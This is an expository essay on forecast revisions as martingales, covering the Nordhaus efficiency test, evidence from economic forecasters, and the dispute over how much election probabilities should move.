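# Forecasts as martingales: the Nordhaus test and predictable drift

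## Why forecast revisions should be unpredictable

A forecast revision is the change from one forecast of an event or quantity to the next. If an economist predicts in January that a country's output will grow by 2% this year, and in April predicts 1.5% for the same year, the revision is minus half a percentage point. If a forecaster raises their estimate of a candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 63%, the revision is plus three percentage points. Rational forecasters revise because they learn something new. Probability theory requires that the revisions they might make next, weighted by how likely each one is, average to zero.

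Because forecast revisions should be unpredictable, an outsider can check a series of forecasts without a better model of the economy or an election. William Nordhaus built a test on this rule in 1987, and economists and statisticians have since argued over related checks on the odds in US elections. The same checks apply to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. But the rule is easy to misstate, and people who apply the usual misstatement will fault forecasters who have done nothing wrong.

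### From two outcomes to a martingale

Let H be the event in question and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Either H happens along with E or it happens without E, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E). Writing P(H|E) for the probability of H given E, this becomes

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The left side of the equation is today's forecast. The right side contains the two forecasts that could replace it tomorrow, each multiplied by the chance that it does.

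Suppose the forecaster gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning and a poll is due. A good poll would move the forecast to 63% and a bad one to 54%, and the forecaster thinks a good poll is twice as likely as a bad one. The expected forecast after the poll is (2/3 × 63%) + (1/3 × 54%) = 42% + 18% = 60%. The possible fall is twice as large as the possible rise but half as likely, so the two cancel.

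Many forecasters know this rule by the name Yudkowsky (2007) gave it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The essay opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. In 1631 he complained that courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt and a good life as proof too, since witches were said to pretend to be good. No set of probabilities allows this, because if a wicked life raises the probability of guilt, a good life has to lower it. Likewise, a forecaster who expects next month's news to raise or lower their probability on average already has a reason to change it today.

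Real forecasts pass through many rounds of news, so the rule needs a general form. Call everything the forecaster knows at a given time the information set. Then

E[p(later) | what is known now] = p(now)

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen in between. A sequence with this property is a martingale: its expected next value, given what is known now, equals its present value. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains the idea through gambling, where a player's fortune over a run of fair bets is a martingale, and states the theorem that matters here: the conditional probabilities of any one event, taken as information accumulates, always form one.

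The proof starts by scoring the event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so that its probability is its expected score. Tomorrow's forecast is the expected score given tomorrow's information. Averaging tomorrow's forecast over everything we might learn by then gives the expected score given today's information, which is today's forecast. The argument doesn't require the score to be 0 or 1, so it also covers the mean forecast of any quantity, such as growth or inflation.

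The rule that revisions should be unpredictable depends on a fixed target and a forecaster who forgets nothing. A forecast of growth "over the next twelve months" has a new target every month, so its changes can be predictable. The rule also fails for most summaries other than a probability or a mean. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post about the forecasting site Metaculus, works out that log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are generally not a martingale even when p is. The problem is worse for medians. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of no overrun and a 40% chance of a $10 million overrun. The median forecast is zero and the mean is $4 million. Once the overrun is known, both will equal the actual figure, which is $4 million on average. The median can therefore be expected to rise by an average of $4 million. This matters when judging forecasts of dates, which forecasters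 often report as medians.

Tests can use the fact that the average revision is zero given everything in the information set. It must be zero after good months, after forecasts above 50%, and after anything else the forecaster could have observed at the time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, write this as E[f × (p(t) − p(t+1))] = 0, where f is any quantity computed from the forecasts up to time t. Past revisions are one such quantity, so serial correlation, a correlation between one revision and the next, counts against a forecaster.

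### Why a person's numbers should obey the rule

The theorem is about conditional probabilities inside a mathematical model. People do not form opinions that way because, as Aldous points out, they would have to list in advance every relevant thing that might happen and assign a probability to every combination. Whether real forecasts or market prices behave like martingales must therefore be tested against data. Whether they *ought* to is a philosophical question, and *Generalized Learning and Conditional Expectation* (2022) names three arguments that they should, based on coherence over time, the value of information, and expected accuracy.

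The coherence argument is that someone whose forecast revisions are predictable will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose they give an event a 50% chance today and are certain to give it 60% tomorrow. If a ticket pays a dollar when the event happens, they will sell it for 50 cents today and buy it back for 60 cents tomorrow, losing ten cents whether or not the event happens. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the full set of bets for someone who is unsure what tomorrow's number will be. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used those bets to defend Reflection, the principle that a person's present credence (degree of belief) should equal their expected future credence.

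The argument from the value of information is based on how learning affects decisions. Huttegger (2014), in *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge*, shows that if learning does not foreseeably lead a person into harmful choices, a martingale principle follows, at least when there are finitely many possibilities. The accuracy argument treats today's credence as an estimate of later ones. If every credence you might hold in future is closer to 0.3 than to 0.5, then 0.5 is a poor credence to hold now. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) derives the expected-value rule from a general version of this idea.

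This all assumes that the forecaster will learn sensibly, and Briggs collects cases where that fails. In one, due to David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, but you should not be 99% sure now. In another, due to William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget the meal and put its probability at 10%, your usual rate of spaghetti dinners. That gives you no reason to doubt that you are eating spaghetti now. Briggs therefore applies the rule in full only to people who are certain that they will update by conditional probability on true evidence, and loosens it gradually as that certainty weakens. The rule does not fully apply to a forecasting team that loses old data between rounds or switches to a worse method, for much the same reason that it does not fully apply to the diner.

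Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that one can represent a set of possible later beliefs as the result of conditioning on evidence if and only if they satisfy a general form of Reflection. Within those limits, then, a forecaster whose average revision is predictably different from zero cannot explain the pattern by citing private evidence, because no evidence would produce it.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst would allow more exceptions. People who expect to join a political camp can foresee growing more confident that two unrelated claims are either both true or both false. Dorst holds that this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to interpret it. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes the mechanism. But Dorst's own essay, *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, assumes that standard Bayesian updating forbids such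 drift, and the tests check for standard updating.

### A predictable direction is allowed

The expected revision to a forecast should be zero, but the direction of the next revision can still be predictable. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and are about to open the newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% sure that your credence is about to rise. You shouldn't raise it in advance, because the likely rise is only one point and is offset by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall. People often misread the rule as a ban on predicting the direction of the next revision. The LessWrong wiki's entry on conservation of expected evidence, for instance, says that anyone who can anticipate updating "in a particular direction" should update now, which is wrong if taken literally.

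The candidate at 60% is a milder case. The forecaster knows that the next revision has a two-in-three chance of being upward, but moving to 63% before the poll would still be a mistake. The mean of the possible later forecasts is 60%, because downward revisions, though less likely, are larger on average.

Revisions are normally skewed in this way when a forecast leans to one side. If all the facts arrived at once, someone at 60% would expect to end at 100% six times in ten and at 0% four times in ten. Partial news will usually lean the same way, since someone who thinks a candidate will probably win should also think good polls are more likely than bad ones. A forecaster watching a favourite pull ahead may therefore be right to revise upward many times in a row. Upward and downward revisions are equally likely only in special cases, such as a forecast near 50% or a quantity whose distribution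 is roughly symmetric.

A forecast is not always more likely to move toward the more likely outcome. Carlsmith uses an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are drifting down a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. Most likely you will see no sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%, toward an outcome you still think is unlikely. The estimate has an 80% chance of rising by two percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by eight.

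The effect is most striking in questions with deadlines. The writer Scott Alexander noticed that a Metaculus forecast had fallen almost every day and asked how suspicious this was. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* replied with an example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the forecast is the probability that at least one roll is a zero. The chance of no zero in ten rolls is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%, so the forecast starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, the forecast changes as follows.

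| Rolls made, no zero yet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a zero by day ten | 65% | 61% | 57% | 52% | 47% | 41% | 34% | 27% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

Each of those numbers is exactly right. On the first day there is a 90% chance that the forecast falls by just under four points and a 10% chance that it jumps by about thirty-five, to 100%, so the expected change is zero. A trader who bet on a further fall would make small gains on most days, but on average the loss on the day of the zero would cancel them. About 35% of such series fall every day to the end, and if someone charted only those, the forecaster would seem to be ignoring the evidence.

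A steady trend in one series is weak evidence of sluggish updating, which means moving only part of the way that the evidence warrants and making up the rest later. The martingale property forbids predictable drift, meaning movement whose *average* could have been foreseen, and estimating that average requires including the sudden jumps as well as the gradual slides. A suspicious trend also doesn't show whether the forecaster has updated too little or too much. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* observes that a person may be drifting because they count the same evidence again each time another acquaintance repeats it. Their forecast has then already moved too far, and jumping to the apparent end of the trend would make it worse.

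Revisions can be more likely to go in one direction than the other, but only within limits. Pruss (2023), in *Predictability of future credence changes*, proves that a Bayesian who updates a finite number of times cannot be certain that their credence will at some point be higher than it is now, or that it will at some point be lower.

### How far a probability can swing

Size is more tightly constrained than direction. Let a probability start at a, and pick some higher level b. Buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, at the fair price of a dollars, and plan to sell if the price ever reaches b. Aldous gives the theorem that governs such plans: no rule for when to stop, so long as it cannot see the future, changes the expected value of a martingale. The ticket must therefore still be worth a on average when you stop. It is worth at least b if the price got there, and at least nothing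 if it did not. Writing q for the chance of getting there,

a ≥ q × b, and so q ≤ a/b

A forecast of probability a has at most an a/b chance of ever reaching a higher probability b. A forecast of 1% therefore has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10%, and no forecast has more than an even chance of ever doubling. The chance equals a/b if and only if the forecast never jumps past b and falls to zero whenever it fails to reach b.

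The bound also applies to falls, because when the forecast that an event will happen falls from 90% to 10%, the forecast that it won't happen rises from 10% to 90%. A forecast of 90% therefore has at most a 10/90, or 1 in 9, chance of falling to 10%.

*The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) also arrives at one in nine, by a different route, for how often the losing team in a game had at some point had a win probability of at least 90%. If probabilities move smoothly and neither team starts above 90%, a team's chance of reaching 90% is its starting probability divided by 0.9. From there it loses one time in ten. The two teams' starting probabilities add up to one, so the total chance is 0.1/0.9, or 1 in 9.

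They then checked the live win probabilities that ESPN published from 2018 to 2024. In 1,848 American football games, they found no excess of blown leads. Of 8,276 basketball games, 6.3% had collapses in a range that should have included at most 5% of games. The basketball probabilities therefore break the rule, but by too little to detect from a handful of famous collapses.

The bounds on individual moves multiply when a forecast swings repeatedly. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers someone whose forecast goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a chance of at most 2/3. Each return has a chance of at most 7/8, because it is also a rise from 70% to 80% in the probability that the event won't happen. Ten round trips therefore have a chance below half a percent, even though each move would be unremarkable on its own.

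Carlsmith also applies the bound to one of his own forecasts. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. His earlier forecast implied less than an even chance of such an increase. He writes that the evidence in between may have been strong enough to justify the change, or the 5% may just have been wrong. One doubling isn't enough to tell which, and he warns against keeping a bad forecast just to look consistent.

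## Testing whether revisions follow one another: the Nordhaus test

Forecast revisions should average zero whatever came before them, so if an economist cuts a growth forecast in April, the July revision should still be zero on average. William Nordhaus turned this into a test that uses only the forecasts.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when it was made. An outsider can't check that directly, because nobody has a list of everything the forecaster knew. But forecasters know their own earlier forecasts, so Nordhaus tested a less demanding condition, weak efficiency. It treats past forecasts as the whole information set and requires forecast revisions and errors to be uncorrelated with past revisions.

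### Running the test

Start with fixed-event forecasts, which are successive forecasts of one outcome made as its date approaches. Subtract each forecast from the next to get the revisions, pair each revision with the one before it, and fit the line

r(t) = a + b × r(t−1) + e(t)

where r(t) is the revision at time t and e(t) is whatever the line leaves unexplained. For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero. A positive slope b suggests sluggish updating, since one cut tends to lead to another. A negative slope suggests that the forecaster overshoots and then backtracks, or that the forecasts contain random noise.

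The slope is easiest to interpret if the forecaster closes a fixed share of the gap between the old forecast and the right one each time. Suppose news should lower a forecast by one point, and the forecaster closes 60% of the gap per round. The revisions are −0.6, −0.24, −0.096 and so on, each 0.4 times the one before, so the slope is 0.4, the share of the gap left open each time. A forecaster who closes 125% of the gap would revise by −1.25 and then by +0.31, which gives a slope of −0.25.

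Many economists instead regress the final error (the outcome minus the forecast) on the latest revision. In the 60% example, the first revision of −0.6 leaves −0.4 still to come, so the slope is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The share of the gap closed each round is 1/(1 + slope).

Most earlier studies used forecasts of different events, such as a one-year-ahead forecast made every year. Nordhaus (1985), the working-paper version of *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that successive forecasts of the same event, which it confusingly calls "fixed-horizon" forecasts, can give a more powerful test. A forecast error includes every surprise between the forecast and the outcome, and those surprises can swamp a small mistake in updating. Revisions avoid this problem because they reflect only what happened since the last forecast, and they are available before the outcome is known.

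Take growth forecasts for a single year of 3.0%, 2.6%, 2.3%, 2.1% and 2.0%. The revisions are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which make three pairs. With a set to zero, the best-fitting slope is the sum of the products of each pair divided by the sum of the squares of the earlier revisions:

b = (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.20/0.29 ≈ 0.69

Taken at face value, this means that the forecaster closes only 31% of the gap each round, that further cuts of about 0.2 points are coming, and that the latest forecast should already be 1.8%. But three pairs are too few to prove anything. The slope rises to 1 if we let the line have an intercept, while the ordinary autocorrelation, which first subtracts the average revision from each one, is 0.25. The run of four cuts is also weak evidence, because if cuts and rises were equally likely, four revisions in a row would share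 a sign one time in eight.

Even a dozen revisions may be too few to detect sluggish forecasting reliably. Arai (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections*, tested this by simulating short series of revisions from sluggish forecasters. At a threshold meant to wrongly flag 10% of efficient forecasters, the autocorrelation test detected between 30% and 53% of the sluggish ones using one target year, and between 69% and 83% using several combined. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, had earlier proposed pooling events in this way. Pooled events are not independent, because forecasts for 2010 and 2011 made at the same meeting respond to the same news. Arai therefore kept the revisions from each meeting together when calculating how large a correlation chance could produce.

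Pooling is especially important for probabilities because their revisions can be very skewed. In the example of the ten-sided die, each correct revision is 1.11 times the one before as long as no zero comes up, so testing that series alone would make a perfect forecaster look extremely sluggish. The slope disappears only when the sample also includes games in which a zero came up.

### What Nordhaus found

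Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of macroeconomic variables, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated. If the tests were independent and either sign were equally likely, the chance of at least 50 positives would be less than one in a trillion. The tests were surely not independent, since forecasts of the same economy respond to the same shocks, but chance is still a poor explanation for so many positive correlations.

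Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, had already examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments made by four major forecasters and by the consensus from 1978 to 1982. They found that forecasters processed shocks slowly, and suggested that forecasters were averse to "inconsistency", meaning large, rapid changes in a forecast. A forecaster whose clients would take a two-point cut as an admission of error might instead cut by half a point four times. The forecaster's private beliefs could then be efficient even though the published forecasts adjust slowly.

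Some later evidence fits this motive poorly. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) found that professional forecasters revise their inflation forecasts rarely and by large amounts, whereas someone who dreaded large changes would revise often and in small steps. In the paper's model, each revision has a fixed cost, so forecasters wait until a change is big enough to be worth making. The paper also found that forecasters are more likely to revise, and revise by more, when they are far from the consensus.

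### Averages can look sluggish when their members are not

Many published forecasts are averages over a panel, and an average can fail the test even if every member is rational when they update. Suppose news warrants a one-point cut, and half the panel makes the full cut in April and the other half in July. The average then falls by half a point each time. More generally, if a random 40% of the panel updates each round, the average closes 40% of the remaining gap. The slope is 0.6, the same as for a single forecaster who always moves 40% of the way.

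The same thing can happen when every forecaster updates every round but each sees different, noisy evidence. A rational forecaster gives a noisy signal only partial weight. Averaging the forecasts cancels much of the noise but doesn't undo the partial weighting, so the consensus moves too little at first and catches up as evidence accumulates.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this reasoning to explain why consensus forecasts underreact. They regressed errors on revisions for US inflation and found a slope of 1.2, which implies that the consensus closes about 45% of the gap each quarter. Across 13 economic variables, the average slope was about 0.7, and eight were significantly positive. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, restate these figures but point out that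 they don't settle how individuals behave, because individual sluggishness would also produce a positive consensus slope. Answering that question requires individual forecasts.

Bürgi and Ortiz (2022), in *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, applied the Nordhaus test to forecasts of US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They regressed each revision on the one before, first for about 250 individual forecasters and then for the consensus.

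| Quarter being forecast | Slope for individuals | Slope for the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | −0.17 | +0.36 |
| One quarter ahead | −0.26 | +0.38 |
| Two quarters ahead | −0.36 | −0.01 |

At the two shorter horizons, individual forecasters in the same survey therefore overshoot, while their average forecast adjusts too slowly. Someone who saw only the consensus would have wrongly concluded that the individuals adjust too slowly as well.

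### Noise can look like overreaction

Suppose each published forecast is the forecaster's real estimate plus an independent random error with variance s², perhaps from rounding or a passing mood. An error that raises one forecast makes that revision too high and, because the error doesn't carry over, the next revision too low by the same amount.

Write u(t) for the error at time t. The latest revision then contains u(t) − u(t−1), and the revision before it contains u(t−1) − u(t−2). They share the term u(t−1) with opposite signs, so noise adds −s² to the covariance of successive revisions. It also adds 2s² to the variance of each revision. If the real estimates are efficient and their revisions have variance v, the slope is

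b = −s² / (v + 2s²)

The measured slope approaches −0.5 as the noise grows relative to the genuine revisions. A slope of zero does not rule out sluggishness in a noisy forecaster, because a covariance of s² between successive genuine revisions would exactly offset the effect of noise with variance s². Comparing revisions two rounds apart helps because they share no error term. Independent noise adds nothing to their covariance, but a forecaster who adjusts only part of the way to new evidence each round will still show a positive one.

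Both distortions probably affect Metaculus, which publishes the median of its users' forecasts. Scott Alexander suspected that this median lags. If events cut the right probability from 80% to 10%, the published figure might fall only gradually, as new users arrive and enter 10%. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found the reverse overall, since a rise on one day predicted a fall on the next. The reversal was more common on questions with fewer predictions, as expected if noise caused it. On the questions with the most predictions, the correlation between one day's change and the next day's was positive, and the author estimated it by eye at roughly 0.1. Over two days, the correlation was about zero or slightly negative.

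A correlation of 0.1 is very small. It implies that a rise of five points will be followed, on average, by a rise of about half a point the next day. This doesn't show that individual users are slow to update, because the median forecast of people who log in on different days could lag by that much anyway. The author also had little confidence that the result applied to any particular question.

### Economic forecasters since 1987

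Bordalo and colleagues regressed forecast errors on forecast revisions for 22 series from two US surveys, covering interest rates and macroeconomic variables such as output and inflation. For the consensus forecast, the slope was positive, a sign of underreaction, in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in nine. For individual forecasters, it was negative in 14 series, and significantly so in eight. Unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, where individuals underreacted too.

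Noise could produce negative slopes here as well, because a mistake that raises a forecast also raises the revision and lowers the forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues therefore regressed forecast errors at one horizon on revisions at another, so that a mistake in one number could not affect both variables. The slopes were still strongly negative, which makes typing slips and rounding an unlikely explanation. The check does not rule out a passing mood that shifted a forecaster's numbers at every horizon.

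Their own explanation is that forecasters give too much weight to whatever outcomes the latest news has made more likely. They estimate that forecasters react about 50% more strongly than they should. The consensus can still underreact, because each forecaster overreacts to their own evidence and doesn't react at all to evidence that only others have seen.

Bürgi and Ortiz think that much of the overreaction comes from keeping annual forecasts stable. A forecaster who raises the forecast for this quarter but wants to keep the annual forecast unchanged has to lower the forecast for a later quarter, and may have to raise it again when that quarter comes. They estimate that this accounts for 40% to 80% of the overreaction, depending on the measure. But the offset they observed directly is small. Across many variables, a one-point rise in the current-quarter forecast went with a fall of about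 0.02 points in the forecast for three quarters ahead, holding the revisions in between constant.

Forecasts from inside the Federal Reserve also give mixed results. *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?* (Messina, Sinclair and Stekler, 2014) studied the Fed staff's forecasts of growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation from 1975 to 2008. Regressions of errors on revisions gave 16 slopes, of which none was significantly positive and four were significantly negative, ranging from −0.35 to −0.83. Chance alone would produce about one significant slope, positive or negative. The staff therefore showed no sign of smoothing their forecasts and sometimes revised them too far. When Messina and colleagues ran the same test on the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they found underreaction for unemployment at every horizon, with slopes from 0.39 to 0.53,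 and strong overreaction for consumer prices at the two shortest horizons. They concluded that no single theory describes how forecasters use information.

The Fed's policymakers, who can see the staff's forecasts, appeared to adjust their own more slowly than the staff did. Arai tested the projections that members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, have published since 2007. The test used the midpoint of the range published after the committee drops the three highest and three lowest projections. Revisions to unemployment had an autocorrelation of 0.53 for the target year 2010 and 0.48 for 2011, compared with 0.00 and −0.03 for the average private forecast. The private forecast is also an average over many people, so averaging is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the two sets of forecasts had slightly different targets.

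The policymakers may have been slow to learn what the financial crisis had done to the labour market. Arai also suggests that they were reluctant to change projections that the public would read as a signal, a motive close to the one Nordhaus and Durlauf proposed. Each result rests on only twelve revisions from an exceptionally turbulent period. The policymakers' inflation projections passed the test in almost every year.

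The horizon also seems to matter. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) studied average forecasts in 89 countries at horizons from zero to ten years and found that longer-term expectations overreact more. Short-term consensus forecasts are often sluggish, but that doesn't mean longer-term ones are too.

### Correcting a forecast that fails

A forecaster who finds a significant slope may want to use it to adjust the next forecast. Croushore (2025), in *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, tested how well this kind of correction works, using information about monetary policy instead of past revisions. About half of the regressions on US growth forecasts from 1971 to 2018 showed that forecasters had used this information inefficiently. Croushore then simulated a researcher who, at each date, estimated the relationship from the previous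 five or ten years of data and used it to correct the next forecast.

None of the 112 versions of this exercise significantly improved the forecasts. Thirteen reduced the typical error, all by less than 2%. In 28 the researcher made no correction, because a preliminary test found no inefficiency. The other 71 made the forecasts worse, four of them significantly. The corrections failed mainly because the estimated relationship kept changing, so a correction that fitted the last few years often did not fit the next.

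Croushore concludes that the data do not support theories in which forecasters absorb information slowly. That seems too strong, because a real inefficiency can be too unstable, or too hard to estimate from a few years of data, to exploit. But the result is a good reason to make corrections small. For forecasts of growth over the coming year, a correction based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, estimated over five years, raised the typical error by about 10% when applied in full and about 2% when halved.

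## Judging whether probabilities move too much: the election-forecast dispute

A forecast can also look wrong because it swings too widely. Over the last five months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, Hillary Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 55% to 85% on FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting site. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader known for *The Black Swan*, thought such swings showed that forecasters did not understand uncertainty. The dispute that followed was about how much a rational forecaster should expect a probability to move before the result is known.

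### A forecast as a price

*Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) starts from the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea that a probability should be a price at which the forecaster would either buy or sell. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins. Foreseeable revisions would then cost them money. Traders call such a ticket a binary option, and Taleb applies option pricing theory to it.

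Taleb concluded that the more uncertain the final vote is, the closer the forecast should be to 50% and the less it should move. Suppose a candidate leads by four points and the final margin follows a bell curve centered on the current lead. If the standard deviation is four points, the chance of winning is 84%, and it falls to 69% if the lead drops to two points. If the standard deviation is 16 points, the same drop in the lead lowers the chance only from 60% to 55%. A forecaster who stresses great uncertainty but moves from 48% to 15%, one of Taleb's examples, therefore seems to contradict themselves.

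Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, argued that FiveThirtyEight's forecast moved too much, citing a fall from 90% in August to 55% in October. (This range differs from the one above, possibly because FiveThirtyEight published several versions of its forecast.) Madeka's explanation was that the forecast didn't properly allow for the time left before the election, since opinion can change more in three months than in three days. Madeka also wrote that a forecaster who expects such large movements should report 50%, but that claim is too strong. If every forecast they might make next month lies between 55% and 90%, today's must too, because it must equal the average of those forecasts.

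### Volatile polls do not steady a forecast

Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepted Taleb's first conclusion, that more uncertainty about the future pulls the forecast towards 50% for a given lead. But Clayton rejected the second, because volatile opinion also makes the lead itself vary more, which pushes the forecast away from 50% again.

The two effects cancel exactly in the simplest case, where the lead follows a random walk that starts level, so that the threshold for winning is also the expected end point. Halfway to the election, the lead's movement so far has the same standard deviation as its remaining movement. The forecast depends only on the ratio of the current lead to that standard deviation. Doubling the volatility doubles both, so the distribution of the ratio does not change. The halfway forecast is uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%,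 so it is as likely to be between 90% and 100% as between 50% and 60%, whether the polls move by ten points a week or by a hundredth of a point.

Clayton also pointed out that conditional probabilities are automatically martingales, so a forecaster who computes them consistently is safe from a guaranteed loss without using option theory. Someone with a better forecast could still profit on average by betting against that forecaster, but Clayton wrote in Nautilus that the bets would be risky, like bets against a casino that offers the wrong odds.

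Taleb and Madeka (2019), in *All roads lead to quantitative finance*, replied that Clayton had used the wrong distribution. Traders price an option from today's lead and the volatility still to come, not from the range of leads that seemed possible at the start. As future volatility grows without limit, the price approaches 50% whatever the lead. They added that Taleb's paper never mentioned FiveThirtyEight, and that they objected to the site's abrupt changes over short periods, not to a move between 55% and 85% over five months.

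This supports the pull towards 50%, which Clayton had already granted, but not the claim that forecasts should be steady. In Clayton's random walk, the forecast at the halfway point remains uniformly distributed however large the volatility becomes. Forecasts will stay near 50% only if the forecaster keeps expecting more volatility than occurs. Clayton thinks Taleb could fairly have argued that forecasters should do this, because a few calm months are weak evidence about the chance of a shock such as the FBI director's letter to Congress late in the 2016 campaign. That would be a criticism of how much volatility the forecasters assumed, and it would need evidence about how far polls move and how wrong they can be.

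### Calibration is a different test

Silver defended his models by pointing to their record. As Clayton describes it in Nautilus, Silver checked how often events happened when his models gave them a particular probability, and how far those probabilities were from long-run averages. His models did well on both. The first check tests calibration. For example, events that a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

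This doesn't answer Taleb, because a forecaster can be calibrated and still move too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who bases each forecast only on the latest piece of evidence. Each forecast is calibrated because it uses that evidence correctly, but the forecasts keep swinging indefinitely without the person becoming any more certain.

Calibration is also hard to establish for elections. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, calculate that if a forecaster gives ten independent events a 70% chance each, any success rate between about 50% and 90% is consistent with calibration. FiveThirtyEight checked its calibration using hundreds of thousands of predictions, but most were repeated forecasts of the same races, in only a few election years.

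The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build a rival forecast for the *Economist*, agreed with Taleb that forecasts should be martingales and that large swings should be rare. But Gelman and colleagues distinguish forecasts from polls, which can move predictably. They write that a well-informed political scientist in July 1988 would have expected the polls to shift towards George H. W. Bush and already included that shift in the forecast. Replying to a reader in *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts*, Gelman (2020) wrote that polls revert towards a mean but forecasts should not.

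Gelman and colleagues also doubted that the theorem covered the forecasts in dispute. They described FiveThirtyEight's method as not Bayesian at all, which undercuts Clayton's assumption in Nautilus that Silver's numbers satisfy the rules because they come from probability models. A sensible model can produce each day's number without making the numbers consistent over time. The *Economist* forecast had a similar flaw, because it used current economic conditions without allowing for how they might change by November. Gelman and colleagues expected that correcting this would have made the forecast less confident of a Biden victory early in the 2020 campaign.

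Forecasters still disagree about how much future movement in the polls to assume. In the summer of 2024, FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden about an even chance of re-election and the *Economist* gave him about one in four, although their polling averages were nearly identical. Gelman attributed much of the gap to how far each model allowed the polls to move before election day.

### How much movement to expect

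Readers of Gelman's post argued over whether anyone can test a single series of forecasts. One commenter objected that being a martingale is a property of a probability model, not of a list of numbers. The same list could be a martingale under Silver's model and not under Gelman's, and an outsider can't see everything either of them knew. Another replied that if a forecast jumps between 1% and 99% every few days, its model is clearly wrong, even if the series is a martingale under that model.

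Augenblick and Rabin's test makes the second commenter's point precise. They define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a stated probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let p be today's forecast and q the next one, so that the average of q is p. Then

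expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

Adding up the steps gives the same result over any period. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a forecast that starts at p has an expected total movement of p(1 − p) by then, whether news arrives daily or all at once. For a forecast that starts at 70%, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

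Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

### When buying low and selling high is sure to pay

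Taleb and Madeka's reply included a trading strategy that rests on the same arithmetic. The trader buys tickets when the forecast is below its starting value and sells when it is above, in proportion to the gap. If the trader holds 2 × (first forecast − current forecast) tickets at each step, where a negative number means having sold them, the profit is

profit = belief movement − (last forecast − first forecast)²

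Taleb and Madeka conclude that a forecaster whose probabilities vary too much is guaranteed to lose money. But a trader betting against the forecaster must choose the bets before knowing how much the forecast will move. With a first forecast of 70%, the profit formula subtracts 0.09 from the movement if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. The trader is certain to profit only if movement will exceed 0.09 in every possible win and 0.49 in every possible loss.

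No rational forecaster is that volatile. Someone at 70% expects the subtracted term to average (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21, which equals their expected movement, so the trader would break even on average. If the forecast climbed from 70% to 80%, 90% and then 100%, movement would be only 0.03 and the trader would lose six cents. The guarantee therefore holds only against a forecaster who the trader already knows will move too much, and one past series of swings can't establish that.

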